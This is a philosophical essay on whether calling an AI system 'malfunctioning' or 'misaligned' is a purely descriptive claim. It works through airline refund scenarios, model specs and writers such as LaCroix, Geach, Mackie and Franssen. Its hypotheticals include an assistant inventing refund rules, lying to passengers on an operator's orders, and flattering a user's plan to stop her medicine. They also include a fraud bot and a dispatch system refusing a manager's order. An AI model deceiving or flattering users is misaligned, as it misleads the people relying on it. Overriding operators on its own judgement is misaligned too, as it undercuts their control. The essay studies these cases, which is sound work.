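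Anthropic adds that this isn't a strict hierarchy, because users keep certain protections that operators can't remove. Operators can limit the help Claude gives users, but they can't make Claude work against them. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks, or deceive users in ways that damage their interests. For example, an airline could forbid Claude to discuss refunds, and Claude should then tell passengers that they will have to ask someone else. But the airline could not have Claude tell a passenger that she isn't owed a refund when she is.

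OpenAI's new Spec includes an example in which the user would gain from a lie. As Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* recounts it, a traveller tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means. The model learns from customer service that the airline makes exceptions only for bereavement. It may not invent a death in the family, and should instead tell the traveller that it failed and ask whether they are willing to pay. The model hasn't done its job by the traveller's standard, but by OpenAI's it would have malfunctioned if it had lied to get the fee cancelled.

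CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models don't fully reflect the updated Spec. This makes it harder to use the Spec as a statement of the models' function, because a company can aim higher than its current product. If a kettle maker hopes to make silent kettles one day, the noisy ones it sells now aren't malfunctioning. But a kettle that leaks is faulty even if its maker only hopes to fix the leaks one day, because people already rely on kettles to hold water. People also already rely on assistants to tell them the truth about refunds, so an assistant that invents a refund rule is more like the leaking kettle.

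### Six ways to settle the function

The parties hardly disagree in the original refund case, since none of them would knowingly have chosen an invented rule. Suppose instead that the airline's rules entitle passengers to cash when it cancels a flight, but the airline instructs the assistant to tell them they can only have a voucher, and the assistant does so.

There are at least six views of whose aims determine what the assistant is for.

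| Whose aims settle the function | Assistant invents a generous rule | Assistant repeats the airline's lie about vouchers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party's, separately | Malfunction for all three | Works for the airline, but malfunctions for the laboratory and the passenger | "Is it broken?" has no single answer |
| The designer's | Malfunction | Malfunction, if the laboratory put honesty first | The designer can define a fault away |
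| Those of whoever has control | Malfunction | No malfunction, if the airline has control | Anyone who takes a system over changes what it is for |
| The operator's within the designer's limits, and the user's within both | Malfunction | Malfunction, if the laboratory's limits forbid lying to users | One party writes the ranking |
| Those that public norms lead people to expect it to serve | Malfunction | Malfunction | Norms for new systems are often unsettled |
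| Nobody's, because the function is not settled | No fact of the matter | No fact of the matter | Even failures that everyone deplores are not malfunctions |

The first view suits malware well, but it needs some limit on who counts as a party. Without one, a student who uses the assistant for chemistry gives it another function, and deployment functions have the same problem. The view also doesn't much help an engineer at the laboratory who has to decide whether the voucher reply is a bug, because "it is broken for her and fine for them" describes her problem accurately but doesn't solve it.

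If the designer's aims settle the function, we have to know who the designer is. The laboratory designed the model, but the airline designed the assistant by writing its instructions. If the airline counts as the assistant's designer, the lie about vouchers is not a malfunction. This view also gives the man who took the detour no grounds to call the feed faulty, because it was designed to hold his attention and it did. The result is easier to accept for malware. People who learn that a program has been stealing their passwords usually stop calling it faulty, call it malware and complain about its author.

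Control seems relevant because it determines who can fix a system, and Artiga's theory already requires some of it. But it is a much stronger claim that a thing's function is set by the aims of whoever controls it. If a criminal took over a hospital's computer and used it to send junk email, the computer would, on this view, be working properly as long as it sent the emails, even if it had stopped showing patients' records. It is also often unclear who controls an AI system. The laboratory controls the weights, the airline controls the instructions, the passenger controls the question, and none of them controls exactly what the assistant replies.

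The fourth view, the layered one, is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic have written down. A lift works in a similar way. Riders choose the floor and the building manager can lock some floors, but neither can make the lift move with its doors open. If it did so because somebody pressed the button, it would be faulty, even though it did what that person asked. Similarly, an airline's assistant is working properly if it tells a passenger the truth about cash refunds against the airline's orders, and is not working properly if it obeys those orders. But if the airline forbids it to discuss the weather and a passenger asks for a forecast, it works properly by declining.

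The weakness of this view is that the party at the top sets the limits. A laboratory could publish a ranking that let operators lie to users whenever they liked, and the assistant would be working properly when it lied about vouchers. Published rankings also have gaps. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. The invented bereavement seems open to this criticism, since making up a death would be wrong on almost any ranking. A ranking may give the least guidance in the hard cases, where we need it most, if those are the cases in which the parties want different things for decent reasons.

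Public norms entitle the passenger to a true answer whatever ranking a laboratory publishes. But those norms can decline. If every company's chatbot lied about refunds for long enough, people might come to trust its answers no more than they trust advertisements, and stop relying on them. The lie would be just as bad, but on this view it might no longer be a malfunction. Public norms are also a much worse guide than the maker's own intentions when someone builds a tool for herself.

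The sixth view is implausible as a general claim, because nobody who knew the facts would defend the invented rule. A more careful version says that there is no fact about malfunction where the parties conflict, and only there. The invented rule would then be a malfunction, and the lie about vouchers would be neither a malfunction nor a success. But the butcher who rigs his scales could then make them no longer faulty just by wanting them to weigh wrongly. The careful version is more convincing about the feed, at least if the company has never presented it as news or as entertainment. The feed held the man's attention and misinformed him, and it isn't clear that there is a further fact about whether it malfunctioned.

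The layered view seems best for assistants, provided that public norms restrict what the party at the top can allow. Similarly, a manufacturer that left out the door lock could not make its lifts sound by describing them as lifts without door locks. Norms then settle whether an assistant may lie about money, and the designer's ranking settles matters that norms leave open, such as whether it may refuse to talk about the weather. OpenAI's ranking already leaves some room for norms. According to Newsroom America, one of the five values in the new Spec is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms. This combination gives no answer where there is neither a ranking nor a settled norm, and the feed may be such a case.

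### Aligned for whom?

Perhaps it is a mistake to ask whether the system is malfunctioning, because the conflict is between people. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) develops an account of misalignment that starts from relations between people and the systems they rely on.

In economics, a principal-agent problem can arise when a principal hands a task to an agent, who may not do it as she would like. A builder, for example, may want to finish quickly while the homeowner who hired him wants the job done well, and she can't see what he has done behind the plaster. In the economists' idealised model, if she knew everything he knew, she could write a contract that made it worth his while to do good work, even though he would still rather finish quickly. And if he wanted exactly what she wanted, he could still do something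 she didn't want because one of them knew something the other didn't. So conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem.

LaCroix applies this to cases in which people hand tasks to an AI system. Unlike a builder, the system has no values of its own to begin with, only an objective that people have given it. A problem can arise whenever this objective differs from what the principal really wants, or when the principal and the system have different information. There may also be more than one principal. LaCroix therefore distinguishes three axes along which things can go wrong:

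1. *Objectives.* The system's formal objective may be a poor stand-in for the true one. The laboratory rewarded approval when it wanted honesty.
2. *Information.* People may be unable to see or check what the system does. The passenger can't tell a real refund rule from an invented one, and the laboratory can't read the assistant's habits off its weights.
3. *Principals.* The people involved may want different things. The airline wants to keep refunds low, and the passenger wants what she is owed.

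Improving a system along one axis may not improve it along the others, and a failure along one can make the others worse. LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crime will happen, to guide police patrols. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests. Police made more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrolled heavily, so the software sends more police there, who make more arrests, which become new data. The residents have the least access to the software and the least chance of correcting it.

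LaCroix calls the people who build, deploy, regulate or use a system its shareholders, and the people it affects its stakeholders, though many people are both. He expects the most serious misalignment where the two groups are distinct, as with the police and the residents. He concludes that misalignment is always relative to some principal or group of principals, so a system can be well aligned for one and badly aligned for another. He thinks it makes no sense to speak of a sufficiently complex system's alignment without qualification, and that we should ask whether the system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

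He also thinks that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, are used in more settings, and affect a wider range of people. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, was easier to align because its makers could state its narrow target precisely and few people have a direct stake in it. This may explain why the six views hardly matter for some systems, because a wrong AlphaFold prediction is wrong for designers, operators and users alike.

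LaCroix's approach has a clear advantage in the case of the lie about vouchers. Calling the assistant broken suggests that an engineer should repair it, but no repair would satisfy both the airline and the passenger. Somebody has to decide whose claim comes first, and LaCroix argues that this decision belongs to institutions, such as regulators, auditors and public consultations, and not to engineering alone.

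But we shouldn't replace all talk of malfunction with talk of misalignment for one party or another, because an alignment problem need not be a malfunction. In LaCroix's sense, a difference in information can be enough for an alignment problem. If the assistant gives the passenger the correct rule and she can't check it, there may be an alignment problem, but the assistant has not malfunctioned. Stakeholders can also include people whose interests the system isn't there to serve, like the players of a slot machine.

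So a claim of malfunction also needs a reason to think the party's aims help determine what the system is for. The six views are rival accounts of what that reason could be. LaCroix's account explains how systems come to fail people's aims, but it doesn't show which of the six views is right.

The crime software predicts arrests rather than crime, so it fails the police if they want less crime but serves them well if they only want more arrests. Either way, it is badly aligned with the residents of the neighbourhoods it sends police to. Whether it also malfunctions when it treats them unfairly depends on whether fair treatment is part of what police software is for. The police might deny that it is, while most residents would probably insist on it.

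LaCroix argues that for sufficiently complex objectives, measuring the degree of misalignment is impossible in principle. To measure how far a system falls short of its true objective, we would have to state that objective formally, and if we could do that, we could have trained the system on it. He may be right that we can't score honesty in general, but we can still recognise particular failures. The airline can compare the assistant's reply with its own refund rules and see that no such rule exists.

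Some philosophers hope to avoid conflicts between principals through a fair procedure that everyone can accept, much as Gabriel suggests. LaCroix replies that agreement about the procedure would not change the other two axes. Even if passengers, airlines and laboratories agreed on exactly what an assistant may tell people about refunds, the assistant could still invent a rule because its training had rewarded approval, and the passenger could still believe it. Nobody would then defend the reply, and it would be reasonable to call it a malfunction.

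## Is "malfunction" a purely descriptive word?

People who call the invented refund rule a malfunction are usually complaining about it. The claim could still be a plain statement of fact, just as "you are standing on my foot" is both a complaint and a fact. A claim is purely descriptive if someone can accept it without approving or disapproving of anything. If "malfunction" is descriptive in this sense, two people with opposite moral views could agree that the airline's assistant malfunctioned. The argument that it is descriptive goes like this:

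1. An artifact's function fixes a standard, which is what the artifact is supposed to do.
2. Whether a particular artifact meets that standard is a matter of fact.
3. To say that an artifact is malfunctioning is to say that it fails to meet the standard.
4. So to say that an artifact is malfunctioning is to report a fact.

This seems right for simple machines. Artiga mentions that many warranties cover only damage that happens in proper use, so a clerk who handles toaster claims has to know what toasters are for and how the customer used theirs. She can decide every claim correctly even if she sees no value in toast.

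Someone might doubt step 2 because standards come from people, whereas a crack in a pipe is there whatever anyone thinks. Baker replies that facts can depend on minds and still be facts. Debts couldn't exist in a world without beliefs and intentions, but you still owe your bank the money you borrowed. Similarly, she says, if you pick up a telephone and hear no dial tone, the malfunction is as much in the world as the telephone is.

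Baker's opponents think that, strictly speaking, only particles exist, and that "telephone" is a convenient word for some arrangements of them. On this view, when the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, its particles moved apart and nothing went out of existence. Baker objects that no arrangement of particles is a malfunction in itself, so this view leaves out what went wrong. But she grants that her opponents can accept "the space shuttle malfunctioned" as true, so the argument above doesn't depend on whether only particles exist.

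Baker, however, thinks malfunction involves values. She calls function and malfunction normative concepts, meaning they concern how things are supposed to be, and she thinks this normativity is part of the world. So we still need to know what kind of "supposed to" is involved, and whether you have to endorse it to agree that a telephone is malfunctioning.

### Good burglars and bad watches

Suppose you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together you know that it is a red car. Geach points out in *Good and Evil* that you could not work out in the same way that it is a good car, by combining the information that it is good with the information that it is a car. "Good" is more like "big" in that its meaning depends on the noun it describes, which is why a big flea is not a big animal.

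"Malfunctioning" also needs a noun. If no water comes out of a stone object in your neighbour's garden, the object may be a malfunctioning fountain or a satisfactory statue. You can't tell that it is malfunctioning until you have some idea what it is.

The noun must also still apply to the thing that malfunctions. Geach notes that a forged banknote is not a banknote, and Toyoshima and Jansen describe a similar reading of "malfunctioning", on which a malfunctioning smartphone is not a smartphone. This reading makes malfunction hard to understand, because if the thing is no longer a smartphone, it is unclear why we should hold it to the standard for smartphones. Davies raised much the same difficulty about hearts.

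Geach thinks that "good" with a noun mainly describes. When he calls a man a good burglar, he isn't recommending the man, though the description might help a commando leader who needs burglars. Some philosophers objected that "good" can't be descriptive, because the qualities of a good knife are nothing like those of a good stomach. Geach replied that every number has a definite square, even though you can't get every square by multiplying by the same number. Likewise, no single description fits every good thing, but once we know what a thing is for, we can say what a good one would be like. If you don't know that a hygrometer measures humidity, you don't yet know what a good hygrometer is.

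The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called a kind "goodness-fixing" if being a thing of that kind sets the standard for being a good one. "Toaster" is such a kind, but "pebble" is not, though a pebble can be good for skimming across a pond. "Neural network" seems closer to "pebble". People train neural networks for many purposes, so we hardly know what to check if told only that one is malfunctioning, whereas "this airline assistant is malfunctioning" is much more informative.

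Alasdair MacIntyre made a related point about what he called functional concepts, such as "watch". From the facts that a watch keeps time badly and is too heavy to carry comfortably, it follows that it is a bad watch. He used such cases against the common view that no evaluation follows from purely factual premises. He also borrowed an example from the philosopher Arthur Prior: if a man is a sea-captain, it follows that he ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do. But this "ought" covers only the duties of the role. The captain of a slave ship who brings it safely into port has done what a captain ought to do, even though morally he ought never to have sailed.

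Claims like "this is a bad watch" and "he is a good burglar" are standard-relative. They are about whether something meets a given standard, and they leave open whether anyone has reason to care about that standard.

### Standards without moral facts

A good test of whether a claim is standard-relative is to see whether a moral error theorist can accept it. Kalf (2018), in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, explains the view, which J. L. Mackie made famous in 1977. When people say that giving to the poor is morally obligatory, they talk as if they were correctly describing a moral property, but there are no such properties. Moral talk is then a little like talk of witches. (*Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes the usual label for Mackie, but agrees that his main thesis was that there are no objective values.)

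Mackie allowed that evaluations can be true. According to an online summary of his book *Ethics*, he gave the examples of skating championships, diving competitions and flower shows. Once the standard is definite enough, whether a contestant has met it is a matter of truth, though the choice of standard is subjective. A judge can be right that one diver entered the water more cleanly than another, even if there is no objective requirement to enter water cleanly.

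Pigden, himself an error theorist, suggests in *Geach on 'Good'* that a good X is, roughly, one that is or does what Xs are "supposed, or required, to be or do", to a high or satisfactory degree. A tool's name gives us part of the requirement. A fly-spray, for example, has to kill flies without hurting people. Such requirements are not mysterious as long as they are those of real people, such as the buyers of fly-spray. Pigden doubts only that there are requirements that belong to nobody, such as a requirement that pleasure should exist whether or not anyone wants it.

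Jonas Olson, a more recent error theorist, likewise accepts claims about what the rules of chess or grammar require. He denies only that there are reasons that apply to us regardless of our aims, roles and rules. So an error theorist can agree that the airline's assistant malfunctioned, reading "the assistant was supposed to give the real rule" as a claim about what its makers required of it.

### Does a malfunction give you a reason?

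Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts*, thinks that "malfunctioning" does more than describe. He starts from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's idea that a fact is normative if it is about the difference that other facts make to what we should do, believe or want. For Franssen, to call an artifact malfunctioning is to express the normative fact that it has certain features and that these give a person a reason not to use it for its purpose. A malfunctioning drill, for example, has features that give a person a reason not to drill with it. In a later piece, he argues more generally that statements evaluating artifacts are normative because the qualities of artifacts give us reasons to use them or not, given our goals.

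The reason applies only to some uses. The fact that an iron is burnt out is no reason not to use it as a paperweight. The reason also need not be conclusive. In one of Franssen's examples, Jack is about to rob a bank and finds that his gun is jammed. He may sensibly take it anyway, since he expects that waving it about will be enough.

An error theorist can accept that there is a reason here if this just means that a jammed gun won't help someone who wants to fire a bullet. Many descriptions bear on what to do in this way. "The bridge is closed" gives you a reason to take another road if you want to cross the river, but it still describes the bridge. Franssen could answer that "malfunctioning" is different because the reason is part of what the word means.

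Another of his examples suggests that it isn't. Jill wants to kill her boss and finds that her gun is jammed too. Some people would say that her wish gave her a reason to use a working gun, though a wicked one. Others would say that a wish to murder someone gives you no reason to do anything that would help. Both groups can agree that the gun is malfunctioning. So the malfunction seems to be a separate fact from the reason it gives to people with certain aims.

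Floridi and colleagues object instead that the definition is too broad, because it would cover petrol cars, whose exhaust is a reason not to drive them.

### Loaded words in the definitions

However, Floridi and colleagues use evaluative words themselves. Their definition of dysfunction refers to what one "justifiably expects" of an artifact, and they describe the side effects in misfunction as "undesirable". Baker requires a "competent" operator. If applying these words requires value judgements, so does applying "malfunction".

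"Competent" is the easiest to deal with, because it can mean having the abilities that the artifact's makers assumed. In Franssen's example, a computer with a virus is malfunctioning to someone who knows only how to run the programs that came with it, but as reliable as ever to someone who knows how to remove the virus. The verdict therefore depends on which user we assume, but whom the makers built the computer for is a factual question.

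Floridi and colleagues leave a full analysis of "justifiably expects" for later. Franssen's account of a similar phrase may help. He thinks that someone who says "the engine ought to start now" means that she is justified in expecting it to start. She can't mean that the engine has a duty, since artifacts don't act for reasons. Her justification may be evidence, such as the tests the engine passed after its repair. Or it may be a promise, if the mechanic told her that it would start, in which case she has a right to a working engine.

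Whether someone made a promise is a fact, but the claim that the promise gives you a right is moral. A purely descriptive definition of malfunction would therefore have to base what you can expect on evidence instead. This works for a faulty copy. If other starter motors of the same type work 99 times in 100 and yours works only 80, the evidence justified you in expecting more.

Evidence is less useful when every copy has the same fault. Once we know that an assistant often invents refund rules, we are justified in expecting it to invent more. We may still expect better of it, as a teacher can expect a pupil to be late and still expect punctuality of him, but this second kind of expectation is more like a demand than a prediction. To keep the definition descriptive, we could report a demand instead of making one, for example by saying that the laboratory requires the assistant to give real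 rules. We could then say that the assistant doesn't do what its makers require, without saying whether they are right to require it.

"Undesirable" is the most difficult of these words. It can mean that people don't want something or that it is bad. The difference hardly matters for a scorched kitchen floor, but it does for the assistant that praised a user's plan to stop taking her medicine. She enjoyed the praise, so if "undesirable" means that users don't want it, the praise was not a misfunction. If it means bad for her, the praise probably was a misfunction, but saying so requires a judgement about what is good for her. Calling something a misfunction is therefore purely descriptive only if we settle whose wishes count.

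### Choosing the standard

Somebody also has to decide which function to judge a system by. Franssen points out that for cutting gypsum blocks, which ruin saws, a worn old saw is a better choice than a new one. The old saw is good if you judge it as a saw for gypsum, but poor if you judge it simply as a saw. Similarly, a petrol car's exhaust counts as a misfunction only if we compare the car with clean ones.

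Calling a system "malfunctioning" can be a factual claim even if someone had to choose the standard it is judged by. Lecturers may disagree about whether the pass mark for an exam should be 40 or 50, and some of their reasons may be moral. Once the mark is 50, it is a fact that a student who got 46 has failed. The choice itself need not be a value judgement. An engineer at the laboratory may judge the assistant by the laboratory's intentions because her job is to find out whether training worked, even if she disagrees with those intentions.

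The objection does succeed against people who don't state their standard. Suppose a company spokesman says the recommendation feed worked normally on the morning it sent a man on a ten-mile detour, and a local councillor says it malfunctioned. The spokesman may mean that it held people's attention, and the councillor that it misinformed them. Both statements could be true. If the two keep arguing after explaining what they meant, they are arguing about what the feed should be for.

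Even under the reproduction account, people have to choose to judge a system by its history rather than its makers' intentions, although the history itself doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. A claim of malfunction is therefore purely descriptive only when its standard is clear, either because the speaker states it or because everyone can tell from the noun, as with "toaster".

### A function described in moral terms

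Some laboratories want their models to be honest, fair or good. Anthropic, for instance, says in its constitution for Claude that it wants the model to be ethical as well as helpful. This threatens step 2 of the argument. If an assistant's function is to be good, checking whether it meets that standard requires judging whether it is good, which looks like a moral question.

Honesty poses little difficulty, because a laboratory can say fairly precisely what it means by the word. It might mean, for example, that the assistant does not state a rule as fact when it has no grounds for the rule. We can then check whether the refund reply broke this requirement. "Honest" is usually a word of praise, but it can be used without praising anyone. A gang leader who complains that his new driver is too honest would mean the same thing by the word as someone who praises the driver for it.

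"Good" is harder because it can mean two things here. The laboratory may want the assistant to act in ways that the laboratory itself considers good. Pigden gives the example of Cecil Rhodes, who admired a captain for his ruthless zeal for the British Empire. Someone who thinks the Empire was unjust won't agree that the captain was a good man, but she can agree that he was "Rhodes-good", meaning good by Rhodes's standards. Pigden is right that this isn't the sort of goodness we want to know about in ethics, but it is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether training worked. She can compare the assistant's replies with judgements that the laboratory accepts and report whether the assistant is "laboratory-good". A claim that the assistant malfunctioned by this standard is descriptive.

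But a laboratory may also want the assistant to do what is really right, even where the laboratory is mistaken. Suppose everyone at the laboratory thinks it is fine to help landlords find legal ways to evict elderly tenants, and the assistant declines to help. By the laboratory's own standards, the refusal was a malfunction. But if the refusal was morally right, the assistant did what the laboratory most wanted. Deciding whether it malfunctioned therefore requires deciding whether it was right to refuse.

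Someone who believes in moral facts can still hold that "it malfunctioned" reports a fact in this case, but it would be a moral fact, and accepting it would mean taking a moral position. An error theorist thinks nothing is really right, so no assistant could ever do what is really right. On that view, this function is as impossible to perform as an amulet's function of warding off evil. On Baker's definition, failing at an impossible function is not a malfunction. She wrote only about physical impossibility, but her reason seems to apply here too. The error theorist could still say that the same assistant malfunctioned when it invented a refund rule, because giving real rules is possible.

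So the argument that "malfunction" is descriptive fails when part of a system's function is to meet a moral standard that goes beyond anyone's actual opinions.

### Thumbscrews, fraud and a refused order

Apart from that exception, if "malfunction" is standard-relative, a thing can work perfectly and be wicked. A thumbscrew, a device for crushing a prisoner's thumb, is malfunctioning if it has rusted solid, but not if it turns smoothly and crushes just as much as the torturer wants. Pigden's modern example is a nuclear missile that someone thinks is evil without thinking that it falls short in any way as a missile. He uses it to argue against Geach that "evil" doesn't always need a noun. Whether or not he is right, "it is an evil thing" and "it is a bad missile" are different judgements, since the missile's critic may accept only the first.

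Now imagine a man who trains an AI system to phone pensioners, pretend to be their bank and persuade them to transfer their savings to him. He is its designer, its operator and its only user, and it does what he wants. It is well aligned with his intentions, and on the intention account it isn't malfunctioning. One day it confuses two account numbers and sends a widow's money back to her. That is a malfunction, and it is also the best thing the system has ever done. (If he had built it on a commercial model whose laboratory prohibits fraud, the model would have malfunctioned by the laboratory's standard every time it helped him.)

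A system can also do the right thing by malfunctioning in a less accidental way. Suppose a manager at a food company orders its AI dispatch system to send out a batch of baby milk that he knows is contaminated, and the system does not send it. The system is working properly if the company built it to hold back contaminated batches whatever a manager orders. But if the company built it to carry out every order from a manager, the refusal is a malfunction, even though it may have saved lives.

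Some people who admire the refusal will want to deny that it could have been a malfunction, and some who think AI systems should do as they are told will want to deny that it was good. Both are treating "malfunction" as a moral criticism. Calling the refusal a malfunction still gives the company a reason to investigate it, even if the refusal was welcome. The system may have recognised that the milk was contaminated, or it may have lost the customer's address. If it had only lost the address, the company could not rely on it to stop the next contaminated delivery, and a customer could be poisoned.

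Franssen agrees that malfunction has no general connection with moral reasons. A malfunctioning artifact isn't necessarily more dangerous to bystanders than a working one, and the quality of your knife has no bearing on whether you ought to kill your neighbour. But he thinks an artifact can be morally good. A public litter bin, for example, gives people a moral reason to encourage its use, regardless of what any of them wants.

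People understandably run the two judgements together. As Pigden says, artifacts usually exist because enough people want what they do. Most of these wants are harmless, so most malfunctions frustrate somebody's reasonable plans. A malfunction is therefore a fairly good sign that something bad has happened, but to call something a malfunction is not to call it bad.

### Which kinds of misalignment can be plain facts?

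If a system's function includes meeting a target, whether a claim of malfunction is purely descriptive depends on the target. Most of the targets below are Gabriel's, but his last one, values, needs two rows.

| The system is for meeting... | Is "it is misaligned, so it is malfunctioning" descriptive? | What we need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's instructions | Yes | What the person said and what the system did |
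| Someone's intentions | Yes | What the person meant |
| Someone's revealed preferences | Yes | What the person's behaviour shows she prefers |
| Someone's informed preferences | Partly | What she would want if she knew more, and what counts as being rational |
| Someone's interests | Only by an agreed measure, such as her health or income | What is good for her |
| The values that a certain group holds | Yes | What the group accepts |
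| What is really right | No | What is really right |

A descriptive question can still be hard to answer. It may be very hard to discover what an assistant's designers meant by "helpful", and they may not have meant anything definite. But this difficulty is like that of finding out what a witness saw, which is a different kind of difficulty from deciding what she should have done about it.

Many warnings about misaligned AI don't fit the descriptive rows. People who worry that AI systems will not share "human values" usually mean that the systems will do bad things, not just that they will depart from some particular group's opinions. Replacing this with a claim about what most people now accept would make it descriptive, but would lose part of the meaning. If most people accepted slavery, a system that refused to help slave-owners would be misaligned with their values, and few of those who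 worry about AI have that sort of failure in mind.

A descriptive claim of malfunction also leaves out much of what people mean when they complain. It doesn't imply that anyone is to blame, since nobody may have been able to foresee the fault. The absence of a malfunction doesn't show that all is well, either. A company may be right that its system is working as designed, but that doesn't show that it should have designed the system that way.

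A malfunction doesn't by itself imply that someone ought to repair the system. Nobody ought to repair the rusty thumbscrew or help the fraudster stop his system from returning people's money. Even on Franssen's account, which makes a reason part of the meaning of "malfunctioning", it is only a reason against using the thing for its own purpose, and you can satisfy it by throwing the thing away. To conclude from the invented refund rule that the laboratory or the airline ought to fix the assistant, we need a further premise, such as that companies ought not to mislead people about money they are counting on. Hardly anyone would reject that premise, which is probably why people seldom notice that they are relying on it.
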